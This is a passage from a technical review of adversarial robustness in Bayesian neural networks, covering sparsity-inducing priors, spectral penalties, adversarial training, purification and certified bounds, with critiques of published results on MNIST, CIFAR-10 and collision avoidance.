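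In 2024, Feng and colleagues called the robustness of larger HMC networks an open question. Newer samplers can handle such networks, but no one appears to have published a test that varies α² in a network of that size and attacks the loss of its averaged prediction. The sampler would have to run long enough for weights the data do not constrain to reach their full prior spread, because MFVI and the exact posterior differ most in those weights.

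## Priors other than the independent Gaussian, and direct penalties on slope

Lowering α² shrinks all of a network's weights together, so the margins tend to shrink along with the slope. A prior that shrinks some weights much more than others could change the ratio between the two. For a linear classifier with output w·x, the smallest L∞ change that brings the output to zero is

|w·x| / Σ|wᵢ|

Suppose that only 4 of the classifier's 30 inputs carry information about the class. In one example, those four equal 1 and the other 26 equal 0. If the informative inputs have weights of 1 and the rest have weights of 0, the attacker needs a shift of 1. If the other 26 inputs instead have weights of 0.5 or −0.5, the output is still 4, but the absolute weights sum to 17 and a shift of 0.24 is enough. Setting those 26 weights to 0 makes the required shift about four times as large, which rescaling all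 the weights by the same factor cannot do.

### Shrinking most weights and sparing a few

The horseshoe prior, a standard choice in regression with many irrelevant inputs, gives every weight its own variance:

wᵢ ~ N(0, τ²λᵢ²)

The weights share a global scale τ, and each has a local scale λᵢ. Both scales have half-Cauchy priors, which peak at zero but have such heavy tails that their mean is infinite. A small τ pulls all the weights towards zero, but a weight with a very large λᵢ can still be large.

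Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out the effect for linear regression with uncorrelated inputs. The posterior mean of a weight is its least-squares value multiplied by 1 − κ, where

κ = 1/(1 + z²λᵢ²)

and z is proportional to τ. It also grows with the amount of data and falls with the noise. An independent Gaussian prior is the case where every λᵢ is 1. Cutting z from 1 to 0.1 is then the same as cutting α² a hundredfold, and the two priors respond very differently:

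| z | Gaussian: loss for every weight | Horseshoe: share of weights that lose over 90% | Horseshoe: share of weights that lose under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 81% | 2% |

At z = 1, the distribution of κ has one peak at 0 and another at 1, and this shape gives the prior its name.

In a BNN, the data also influence τ. If most weights in a layer are small, the posterior favours a small τ, which narrows the distribution of the weights that the data do not constrain, such as those on pixels that are always black. This should make a sampled BNN less erratic on noisy images than one with an independent Gaussian prior, although the heavy tails will still make a few of the unconstrained weights large.

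The heavy tails are a drawback for robustness in another way. Under the horseshoe prior, the expected size of a weight is infinite, and so is Blaas and Roberts' bound on the slope. The regularised horseshoe limits the damage by changing the variance of each weight to

τ²λᵢ²c² / (c² + τ²λᵢ²)

This is close to τ²λᵢ² when that is small, and it never exceeds c². Arnstad and colleagues use this version mainly because extreme scales make sampling difficult.

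Their own proposal, the Dirichlet scale mixture prior, divides a total variance of τ²λⱼ² among the weights that lead into hidden unit j, so a larger share for one weight leaves less for the others. Weight k receives a fraction ξⱼₖ of the total. The fractions come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter controls how even they are. With 30 inputs and a concentration of 0.1, the value in the paper's code, the division is about as uneven as if four inputs shared the variance equally and the rest got none. Dividing a total variance also replaces width scaling, because the expected sum of a unit's squared incoming weights does not grow with the number of inputs.

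Arnstad and colleagues tested two versions. The Dirichlet horseshoe gives λⱼ a half-Cauchy prior, and the Dirichlet Student's t gives it one with lighter tails. On a dataset of shellfish measurements, they could set about 90% of the Dirichlet horseshoe network's weights to zero before its predictions got noticeably worse. The predictions of the networks with Gaussian and regularised horseshoe priors got worse once 40–50% of the weights had been set to zero.

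### The test on breast cancer data

In the robustness test, networks had to classify 569 tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements of each tumour's cell nuclei. Arnstad and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 16 units on 80% of the cases and sampled the posterior with a self-tuning version of HMC. On the 114 test cases, accuracy was 93.9% with the Gaussian prior and 96.5% with the other three priors, a difference of three patients.

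They took two measures of robustness from earlier work by Luca Cardelli and colleagues. The first, p₁, is the posterior probability that some change within the attack radius moves a network's class probabilities by at least a distance δ. The second, p₂, is the posterior probability that some such change alters a network's predicted class. To estimate both, they ran FGSM separately on each of 100 sampled networks. They called a case safe if no network changed its label, unsafe if every network did, and partially safe otherwise. These are the shares, in per cent:

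| Prior | Safe | Partially safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | 58.3 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| Regularised horseshoe | 58.3 | 39.5 | 2.2 |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 62.7 | 34.0 | 3.3 |
| Dirichlet Student's t | 76.1 | 21.1 | 2.9 |

The Gaussian prior had by far the most unsafe cases and tied with the regularised horseshoe for the fewest safe ones. On p₁, the Dirichlet Student's t network was the most stable, and the regularised horseshoe also did well. The Dirichlet horseshoe was more sensitive to small changes.

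Arnstad and colleagues do not state the attack radius for the table, so readers cannot compare the shares with results from other work. They give the number of posterior samples as 100 in the text but 4,000 in the table's caption. If the test covered all 114 cases, the regularised horseshoe's advantage over the Gaussian in unsafe cases is about 3.5 standard errors, and the Dirichlet Student's t network's advantage in safe cases is about 2.9. The Dirichlet horseshoe's lead of 4.4 points in safe cases could easily be due to chance. These comparisons do not account for variation between training runs or data splits.

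A larger problem is that the attack never targeted the averaged prediction. Each network received its own altered input, so a case can count as unsafe even if no single change would fool the average. A case can also count as safe when some allowed change would alter the BNN's label, because FGSM tries only one change per network. The BNN's label is guaranteed to hold if the networks all agree on the clean input and no allowed change alters any of their labels, but FGSM cannot establish that second condition. A test with PGD might give a different ranking.

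The comparison also does not separate the effect of the prior's shape from that of its scale. Arnstad and colleagues do not give the variance of their Gaussian prior. By their formula, the global scale τ of the other three priors had a median of only about 0.007 before training, and the sampler could then adjust it to fit the data. The Gaussian network may have done worse because its prior variance was too large or because that variance was fixed. A fairer baseline would be an independent Gaussian prior whose variance the sampler learns along with the weights.

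Sparsity does not obviously explain the ranking either. The regularised horseshoe had the fewest unsafe cases here, but its network had a higher effective number of parameters than the Gaussian one on the shellfish data. The Dirichlet horseshoe network was the easiest to prune, but it was less stable on p₁ than the Dirichlet Student's t network. The two datasets differ, so this is only a hint that something other than the number of active weights matters.

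The sampler also had trouble with the Dirichlet priors. In a simulated regression with 100 examples, the ratio of divergent transitions (simulated paths with large numerical errors) to samples was 0.59 for the Dirichlet horseshoe and 0.35 for the Dirichlet Student's t, against 0.004 for the Gaussian. Arnstad and colleagues found that the networks' outputs had converged reasonably well even though the individual weights had not. However, attackers look for inputs where the output behaves unusually, so convergence on ordinary inputs offers limited reassurance.

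### Penalising the spectral norm

A designer who wants a flatter network can also penalise its steepness directly. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, start from a bound for one layer with weight matrix W, biases b and activation function f. If an attacker changes the layer's input by ξ, then

E‖f(W(x + ξ) + b) − f(Wx + b)‖ ≤ Lip(f) · E‖W‖₂ · ‖ξ‖

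where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function and ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm. This is the same ingredient that Blaas and Roberts used in their layer-by-layer bound. But where they hoped to lower the expected norm through α², Zhang and colleagues restrict it in every layer during training. In outline, the objective becomes

ELBO − γ Σ E‖Wˡ‖₂

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The expected norm has no simple formula, so Zhang and colleagues' code uses a bound with three terms. One of them is a simulated average of the largest random deviation among the layer's weights.

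The spectral penalty and a smaller α² constrain weight matrices differently. A Gaussian prior penalises the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. It therefore penalises a matrix with singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2 as much as one with 4, 0, 0 and 0, since both sums are 16. The spectral penalty is twice as high for the second matrix, because that matrix can stretch an input change fourfold instead of twofold. This penalty lets a layer respond to many features of the image, as long as it does not respond too strongly to any one of them.

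The KL term in MFVI also pulls each weight's standard deviation towards α, from above or below, whereas the spectral penalty only pushes it down. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method can reduce the model's epistemic uncertainty and present this as further confirmation of robustness. But low uncertainty does not imply robustness, and reducing it may make unfamiliar inputs harder to recognise.

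If training used the exact expected norm, the penalty would amount to a change of prior. Define a new prior

p̃(θ) ∝ p(θ) · exp(−γ Σ‖Wˡ‖₂)

which makes steep layers less probable. Since KL(q ‖ p̃) equals KL(q ‖ p) + γ Σ E‖Wˡ‖₂ plus a constant, maximising the penalised objective is the same as running MFVI with p̃. Under this prior, the weights within a layer depend on one another. One could also sample its posterior with HMC, which would separate the effect of the prior from that of the mean-field approximation.

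Zhang and colleagues reported that the method improved robustness for several kinds of BNN and several attacks. Feng and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST with the published code and attacked it in two ways, first with the original evaluation and then with a corrected one. The original attack followed the gradient of one randomly chosen network instead of the averaged prediction, and it applied the softmax twice. Its PGD steps were also at least 10,000 in size, so every step threw pixels to one end of their allowed range. The corrected version averages 20 posterior samples and takes steps of a tenth of the radius. These are the robust accuracies, in per cent:

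| L∞ radius | Evaluation | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Original | 44.2 | 11.4 |
| 0.16 | Corrected | 24.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | Original | 25.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Corrected | 8.6 | 0.04 |

Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit at a radius of 0.16, but even the faulty PGD attack reduced accuracy there to 11.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

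Feng and colleagues report no significant gain from the penalty, but their table has no figures for the same network trained without it. The re-run therefore shows that the penalty did not make this network robust. It does not show whether the penalty helped a little, and it did not cover the CIFAR experiments.

The failure at these radii is unsurprising. The spectral norm limits how much the output can change for a given L2 change in the input, and an L∞ radius of 0.3 on MNIST allows an L2 change of up to 8.4, nearly the L2 norm of a typical digit image. The penalty also does not prevent the margins from shrinking along with the slope.

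### Priors on functions

A designer can also decide what outputs the prior should produce and derive the prior on the weights from them. Arnstad and colleagues describe two such approaches. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues penalise networks whose predictions stray far from those of a simpler base model. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* adjusts the prior on the weights until the resulting functions resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process.

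The second approach can change the slope without changing the spread of the outputs, whereas in a ReLU network without biases, changing α² always changes both by the same factor. A Gaussian process with the common squared-exponential kernel has two settings, the standard deviation σ of its output and a length scale ℓ, the distance over which the output changes substantially. The slope along any one input has standard deviation σ/ℓ, so doubling ℓ halves the typical slope and leaves σ unchanged.

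A long length scale ℓ can still produce a network that ignores its input. An attacker who shifts all 784 MNIST pixels by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's signs changes the output by about 63σ/ℓ, to first order. Keeping this change below σ requires ℓ above 63. But two digits of typical brightness are at most about 13 apart, so with ℓ at 63 the prior correlation between their outputs is at least 0.98, and before training the network gives nearly the same output for both.

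Using different length scales for different directions might avoid this. The prior could favor functions that vary freely in directions where the training images vary and are nearly flat in the others. This would weaken attacks that leave the data manifold while still letting the network tell digits apart. It would protect less against changes along the manifold.

Feng and colleagues' attacks on function-space variational inference do not settle whether this would work, because that method is designed to give good uncertainty estimates rather than a flat response to small input changes. An informative test would vary the length scales while keeping σ and the architecture fixed, and measure both clean accuracy and accuracy under an attack on the averaged prediction.

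## Adversarial training and certified bounds

A prior can make steep networks improbable, but the designer chooses it without reference to any particular image or attack. Training can instead build robustness into the likelihood by scoring each network on attacked versions of the training images. A designer can also try to prove that no change within the attack radius alters a trained network's prediction.

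### Training a BNN on attacked images

Adversarial training is the best-known defence for ordinary networks. At each step, the training program attacks the current images with PGD and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined this with MFVI. Their method maximises

Σ min E_q[ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ′, θ) ] − T · KL(q ‖ p(θ))

where the minimum is over all altered images xᵢ′ within the attack radius of the training image xᵢ, and T is a weight on the KL term. This is the ELBO with every training image replaced by its worst allowed version.

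The new objective acts directly on the slope. To first order, the worst L∞ change of radius ε raises the loss on an image by

ε Σⱼ |∂ℓ/∂xⱼ|

so training penalises a steep loss at each training image, whereas a small α² penalises every weight. Liu and colleagues added random weights because adversarial training controls the slope at the training images but can leave it large at test images. They hoped that randomness would help there.

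They tested the method on CIFAR-10, on STL-10 (larger photographs, with only 5,000 for training) and on ImageNet-143, a 143-class subset of ImageNet. The prior was an independent Gaussian with a variance of 0.0025 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0225 on the other two. T was 1 on CIFAR-10 and 1/50 on the others. With the smaller T, the penalty on the STL-10 network's means was about as strong as in an unmodified BNN with a prior variance of 1.1.

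Liu and colleagues describe the prior's standard deviation as "not sensitive" but give no figures. Batch normalisation may partly explain the low sensitivity they report. Multiplying all the weights that feed a normalised unit by the same number leaves its output unchanged, so the size of those weights matters less than it did in Blaas and Roberts' network.

These are the accuracies they reported, in per cent, at several L∞ radii:

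| Dataset and training | No attack | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network, adversarial training | 80.3 | 58.3 | 31.1 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN | 79.7 | 68.7 | 45.4 | 18.6 |
| STL-10, ordinary network, adversarial training | 63.2 | 46.7 | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| STL-10, Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 51.8 | 37.6 | 21.1 |

On ImageNet-143, Adv-BNN was 24.6% accurate at a radius of 0.02, compared with 7.5% for the ordinary network.

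A BNN without adversarial training gained no robustness, and Liu and colleagues concluded that a BNN has no defensive value by itself. They also found that attacks computed on an undefended ordinary network reduced the undefended BNN's accuracy about 85% as much as attacks computed on the BNN itself. The same was true in the other direction, so the two networks evidently had much the same weaknesses.

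### A stronger attack on Adv-BNN

Liu and colleagues drew one new set of weights at each step of their PGD attack. They expected the noise to cancel over many steps, and accuracy hardly changed when they increased the number of steps from 20 to 1,000. But if the step size is fixed, the last steps are as noisy as the first, so adding steps may not make the attack stronger.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, averaged the gradient over several weight samples at each step. He used the published STL-10 networks and ran every attack for 150 steps. He also retuned the adversarial training of the ordinary network, and trained a new Adv-BNN on images attacked with the averaged gradient. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

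| Training | No attack | 0.035, one sample per step | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one sample per step | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, retuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN, as published | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, trained with averaged attack | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

An ordinary network has only one gradient, so averaging does not apply to it. Against the stronger attack, the published Adv-BNN was no more robust than the ordinary network at 0.035 and slightly less robust at 0.07. The retrained version was more robust than the ordinary network by 0.6 and 2.6 points, respectively. Zimmermann thought this advantage might merely reflect the choice of training settings.

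The published Adv-BNN does have 6 points more clean accuracy than the retuned ordinary network. However, retuning had lowered clean accuracy and increased robustness. Liu and colleagues' ordinary network scored 63.2% without an attack, 27.4% at 0.035 and 7.0% at 0.07. Linear interpolation between the two ordinary networks gives robust accuracies of about 28.5% and 8.3% at Adv-BNN's clean accuracy of 59.9%. Adv-BNN's robust accuracies of 30.3% and 8.6% are close to these values, so most of its apparent advantage comes from a different balance between clean and robust accuracy.

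Zimmermann's attack still averages the gradients of the networks' separate losses, so an attack on the loss of the averaged prediction might lower the Adv-BNN figures further. He did not re-test CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-143 because of problems in the published code, so the 14-point gain on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.035 was measured only with the weaker attack.

### Whether the result is still a posterior

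When an attacker can lower the probability of whichever label is correct, the worst-case probabilities of an image's possible labels no longer sum to one. For example, if a network assigns two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the attacker can lower the correct label's probability by 0.2, the worst-case values are 0.4 and 0.2, which sum to 0.6. Multiplying such values by a prior gives a usable distribution over the weights, but that distribution does not come from applying Bayes' rule to a model of how the labels arise.

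*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) avoids the difficulty by using generalised Bayesian inference, in which a chosen loss replaces the negative log-likelihood. It defines a robust posterior for generalised linear models as the distribution that minimises a variational objective with an adversarial loss. The paper's guarantees concern the loss on new data, with or without an attack, but do not establish that the prediction for a particular input is safe.

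A method that Ye and Zhu called Bayesian adversarial learning (2018) has a more serious problem. It alternates between two random draws. One draws weights θ given an altered training set D′, and the other draws an altered training set given the weights:

p(θ | D′) ∝ p(θ) · exp(−L)

p(D′ | θ, D) ∝ exp(L − c)

Here L is the loss of the weights on the altered data, and c is the attacker's penalty for changing the data. Drawing θ and D′ alternately is called Gibbs sampling. It produces samples from a joint distribution of θ and D′ if both formulas are conditionals of that distribution.

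*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* proves that no such joint distribution exists. The first formula requires the part of the joint distribution that links weights and data to be exp(−L), while the second requires exp(L). They could agree only if L were the sum of a term that depends only on the weights and a term that depends only on the data, and such a loss could not measure how well the weights fit the data. The sampler therefore does not target a valid posterior, though it might still produce useful networks.

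### The attacker as a random channel

In the same paper, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua propose treating the attacker as a source of random corruption. A channel p(x′ | x, θ) describes the altered images x′ that the attacker might produce from x. During training, they model each label as if it came from the altered image:

p(y | x, θ) = E[ p(y | x′, θ) ]

where the expectation is over the channel. They fit an MFVI posterior by maximising

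E_q[ Σ E[ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ′, θ) ] ] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

Moving the logarithm inside the expectation makes the objective easier to optimise and, by Jensen's inequality, keeps it below the true ELBO. Adv-BNN trains on the worst attack it can find for each image, whereas this method averages over a distribution of attacks. If the channel always produced the worst attack and a single weight setting replaced the posterior, the method would reduce to standard adversarial training.

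The experiments do not quite match this model, in which the altered image comes first and the label follows from it. One of the tested channels is a second neural network that receives the correct label as an input. As with Adv-BNN, the likelihoods of the possible labels then need not sum to one.

On MNIST they used a small convolutional BNN with a prior variance of 1, and attacked it within an L2 radius of 2. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is as large as shifting every pixel by 0.07. The first three columns give accuracy in per cent:

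| Defence | No attack | One-step attack | PGD, 50 steps | Average loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 32 | 6 | 16.3 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87 | 44 | 14 | 14.9 |
| One-step attacks plus noise | 96 | 81 | 67 | 3.6 |
| Learned attacker | 96 | 81 | 60 | 4.6 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97 | 86 | 70 | 2.9 |
| Offline purification | 87 | 80 | 77 | 10.7 |
| Online purification | 89 | 83 | 81 | 4.1 |

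The mixture adds only Gaussian noise to an image 40% of the time. Otherwise it makes a one-step attack of radius 1, using one of three objectives. The resulting BNN was still 70% accurate under an attack with many more steps and twice the radius. Leaving clean images out of training greatly reduced accuracy on them, to 59% when the BNN trained only on the learned attacker's images.

Arce and colleagues use a weak baseline. Their "standard adversarial training" used one-step attacks, whereas Liu and colleagues trained with ten steps of PGD. Training on one-step attacks can make a network robust only to those attacks, and the baseline's accuracy falls from 44% to 14% when the attack takes more steps. Adding noise to the same kind of attack raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67% and clean accuracy from 87% to 96%. The rise in clean accuracy suggests that the baseline had trained poorly in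 general. A comparison with PGD-based adversarial training would show how much the random channel itself contributes.

Results vary on the other datasets, which are small tables of numbers. On wine quality, PGD raised the undefended BNN's typical error from 0.75 to 15.2, and training on the mixture of attacks kept it at 1.1. On Californian house prices, training on the mixture left a larger error under PGD (0.52) than no defence did (0.43). Standard adversarial training gave an error of 1.69, another sign that this baseline was faulty.

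### Undoing the attack before predicting

The two purification methods in the table leave training unchanged and try to infer the clean image at prediction time. They weight each training image xᵢ by how probable it is that the channel would turn it into the observed input x′. The prediction is then a weighted average of what the sampled networks predict for the training images:

p(y | x′, D) ≈ Σₛ Σᵢ wₛᵢ p(y | xᵢ, θₛ), with wₛᵢ proportional to p(x′ | xᵢ, θₛ)

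The offline version gives each sampled network the same total weight, while the online version gives more weight to networks under which the observed input is more probable. The networks do not classify the attacked image itself in either version, so the method works much like looking up the most similar training images.

This makes the score of 81% hard to interpret. Arce and colleagues do not say whether PGD attacked the whole system or only the BNN. An attack on the BNN alone would miss the component that now determines the answer, and an attack on the whole system could be weakened by masked gradients. If the channel adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two nearest training images are 6 and 7 units from the input, the nearer one gets about 2 × 10¹¹ times as much weight, and a small change to the input hardly alters the prediction. The gradient is close to zero,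 even though a larger change within the radius might make a different image the nearest. An adaptive attack, which Feng and colleagues recommend for any defence, would have to search for that change.

Purification also gives poor probabilities. Online purification has an average loss of 3.5 on clean images, compared with 2.3 for guessing uniformly among the ten digits. It is right 89% of the time but extremely confident when it is wrong, so it cannot reliably flag doubtful cases, which is the purpose of using a BNN here. It takes about 2.5 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for the ordinary BNN. Training on the mixture of attacks roughly doubles the time per training step but does not slow prediction.

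### Two kinds of guarantee

Unlike an attack, a proof gives a lower limit on robust accuracy that errors in attack code cannot inflate. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) defines two properties to prove about a region of inputs, such as all images within the attack radius of a given image.

Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a network drawn at random gives a safe output for every input in the region:

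P_safe = P( f(x; θ) is safe for every x in the region )

Decision robustness holds if the BNN's prediction, the class with the highest averaged probability, is correct for every input in the region.

A BNN's decision can be robust when P_safe is low, and it can be wrong when P_safe is above one half. Suppose a BNN averages three confident networks, each of which misclassifies inputs in a different part of the region. No single input fools more than one of them, so the BNN's answer never changes, although P_safe is zero. Now suppose that 60% of the posterior's networks give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.55 throughout the region, and the other 40% give it 0.05. P_safe is 0.6, but the averaged probability is only 0.35, so the BNN is wrong. If P_safe is exactly one, the decision is always robust, because a class that every network ranks first also has the highest average probability.

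When Arnstad and colleagues compared priors, they only estimated a quantity close to probabilistic robustness, whereas Wicker and colleagues aim for bounds that hold for the whole posterior.

### Adding up safe boxes

The method first appeared in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), which gave lower bounds on P_safe. The 2023 paper adds upper bounds and decision robustness. The lower bound on P_safe takes four steps:

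1. Draw a weight setting from the posterior and build a box around it, so that each weight can vary within an interval.
2. Push the region of inputs and the box of weights through the network together, to find a range that contains every possible output.
3. If the whole range is safe, add the box to the list of safe boxes.
4. Repeat, and then add up the posterior probability of all the safe boxes, allowing for any overlaps.

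Interval propagation carries out the second step with simple arithmetic. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.36 and 0.66. Adding such intervals gives a range for a unit's total input, ReLU replaces the negative part of that range with zero, and the next layer starts from the result. Linear bound propagation carries upper and lower linear functions through the layers instead of fixed intervals. It usually gives tighter ranges but takes longer.

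MFVI makes the last step easy. The weights are independent Gaussians, so the probability of a box with ends lᵢ and uᵢ is a product of one-dimensional probabilities:

P(box) = Π [ Φ((uᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ) − Φ((lᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ) ]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. If the weights depended on one another, the calculation would be an integral over thousands of dimensions.

The bound for decision robustness uses the same boxes, whether or not they are safe. For the correct class, it multiplies each box's probability by the lowest class probability in that box, adds the results, and counts the uncovered part of the posterior as zero. For a wrong class, it uses the highest class probability in each box and counts the uncovered part as one. Suppose the boxes cover 90% of the posterior, and in each of them the correct class has a probability of at least 0.8 and every wrong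 class at most 0.15. The correct class then has an averaged probability of at least 0.72 and each wrong class at most 0.235, so the decision is certified. If the boxes cover only half of the posterior, the bounds are 0.40 and 0.575, and the proof fails even though the BNN has not changed.

HMC returns a finite list of weight settings, so each box shrinks to a single point with a known probability. This makes certification faster and covers every sampled network, but it certifies only those networks, not the posterior they were drawn from. This is the relevant guarantee for a BNN that always predicts with the same saved samples.

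### Certified results

The largest test used an aircraft collision avoidance system of 40 small BNNs, which advise a pilot to turn left, turn right or carry on. Wicker and colleagues divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions. They counted a region as safe if they could prove P_safe was above 0.98, and as unsafe if they could prove it was below 0.05. About 74% of regions were safe, 21% were unsafe, and the method could not classify the remaining 6%. The system was 92% accurate without attacks, so roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not certified as robust. The calculation took 61 hours.

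For two regression tasks and MNIST they calculated certified radii in L∞:

| Task | Prior variance α² | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | 0.5 | P_safe above 0.7 up to a radius of about 0.03, and below 0.7 from about 0.06 |
| Output of a power plant | 0.25 | P_safe above 0.7 up to about 0.18, and below 0.7 from about 0.32 |
| MNIST | 2 | Lower bound on the correct class's probability averages above 0.5 up to 0.075 |

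The MNIST figure is an average over 1,000 images, not the share of images that the method certified. The radius is a quarter of the usual 0.3. They also certified uncertainty. When they showed the MNIST network clothing images from FashionMNIST, the bounds on average ruled out a confidence above 0.4 for attacks of radius up to 0.06. This is a guarantee against the kind of attack that Feng and colleagues used to make foreign images look familiar, though at a much smaller radius.

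The mean-field figures are difficult to reconcile with the settings in the paper. For the collision avoidance networks, the paper specifies five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the sampled weights. An interval of that width contains at most 98.8% of one weight's probability. Each network has about 1,255 weights and biases, going by the description, so a box can contain at most 0.988 to the power of 1,255, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, of the posterior. Five such boxes cannot show that P_safe is above 0.98. To reach that level, a single box would have to extend about 4.3 standard deviations in every direction, or about 5.2 for the MNIST network, which has roughly 100,000 weights. The experiments may have used wider boxes than the paper states, or the code may have calculated the probabilities differently. Either way, the certified figures need to be recalculated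 before a safety case relies on them. The HMC results are unaffected because they do not depend on box widths.

In the collision avoidance test, HMC networks had higher average lower bounds on the decision than mean-field networks, which Wicker and colleagues took as further evidence that HMC is more robust. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the inference method, because the HMC networks had a prior variance of 2.5 and the mean-field networks 0.5, and the two also used different kinds of box.

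### Training for a certificate

*Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to train BNNs that are easier to certify. It modifies the cross-entropy likelihood to account for the worst change within the attack radius, using bound propagation instead of an attack. If the correct class's probability can really fall to 0.5, an attack might find only 0.6, which underestimates the worst-case loss, and a bound might give 0.3, which overestimates it. Training on the bound therefore pushes the network towards weights for which the bound is tight, as well as towards robustness. Wicker and colleagues reported certifiably robust BNNs on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and somewhat better uncertainty estimates.

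Wicker and colleagues used this training for the MNIST and traffic sign networks in their 2023 certification paper. The traffic sign task was to tell a speed limit sign from a construction warning, using a convolutional BNN with 471,000 weights. Without robust training, the BNN was 98% accurate, but they could not certify any images. With robust training, accuracy fell to 72%, and they certified 53.8% of 250 test images at an L∞ radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius for CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that a system this inaccurate is not fit for use.

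### Prior variance and the tightness of the bounds

Interval propagation assumes every weight takes its least favourable value at the same time. Suppose each first-layer weight has a posterior standard deviation of 0.05. A typical MNIST digit has pixel values that sum to about 100 and an L2 norm of about 9, so the total input to a hidden unit has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.45. But a box that extends 5.2 standard deviations in every weight allows that total to move by 26 in either direction, nearly 60 times as much. Each further layer widens the range. Wicker and colleagues found that the gap between the certified safe and unsafe radii grew with both the width and the depth of the network.

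A wide prior makes this worse because the weights on pixels that are always black keep the prior's standard deviation, α. With an attack radius of 0.1, each such pixel can add up to 0.1 × 5.2α to the range on either side. That is 0.16 with a prior variance of 0.1, and 0.74 with a variance of 2. Ten such pixels at the larger variance widen the range by 7.4 on either side, before counting any pixel that matters. A small α² should therefore lead to larger certified radii, whether or not the BNN is harder to attack. The prior variances in Wicker and colleagues' experiments range from 0.25 to 2.5, but the task or the inference method changes along with them, so the size of this effect cannot be determined from the results.

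The box method also ignores the cancelling slopes on which the argument for a wide prior depends, because it chooses the worst input separately for each box. For example, the earlier BNN averages two networks whose logits favour the correct class by 3 + 10t and 3 − 10t, where t is the distance from the data manifold. If an attacker can choose t between −0.3 and 0.3, the averaged probability of the correct class is always about 0.75 or higher. The box method instead evaluates the first network at t = −0.3 and the second at t = 0.3, where each gives 0.5, so its lower bound is 0.5. With limits of −0.5 and 0.5, the bound falls to 0.12, which is too low to certify the prediction, although the BNN is still correct for every allowed input.

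*BNN-DP* (2023) might avoid some of this loss. It treats the layers of a BNN as successive steps of a random process and bounds the averaged decision by dynamic programming, which splits the problem into a simpler one for each layer. For a final layer without a softmax, as in regression, the average over that layer's weights depends only on their means, so their spread has no effect on it, whereas a box would have to cover that spread. Because the method averages over weights before searching for the worst input, it could in principle also account for opposite slopes cancelling across a BNN's networks. How much of this cancellation the bound captures depends on how closely the method's simplified functions follow the true average at each layer.
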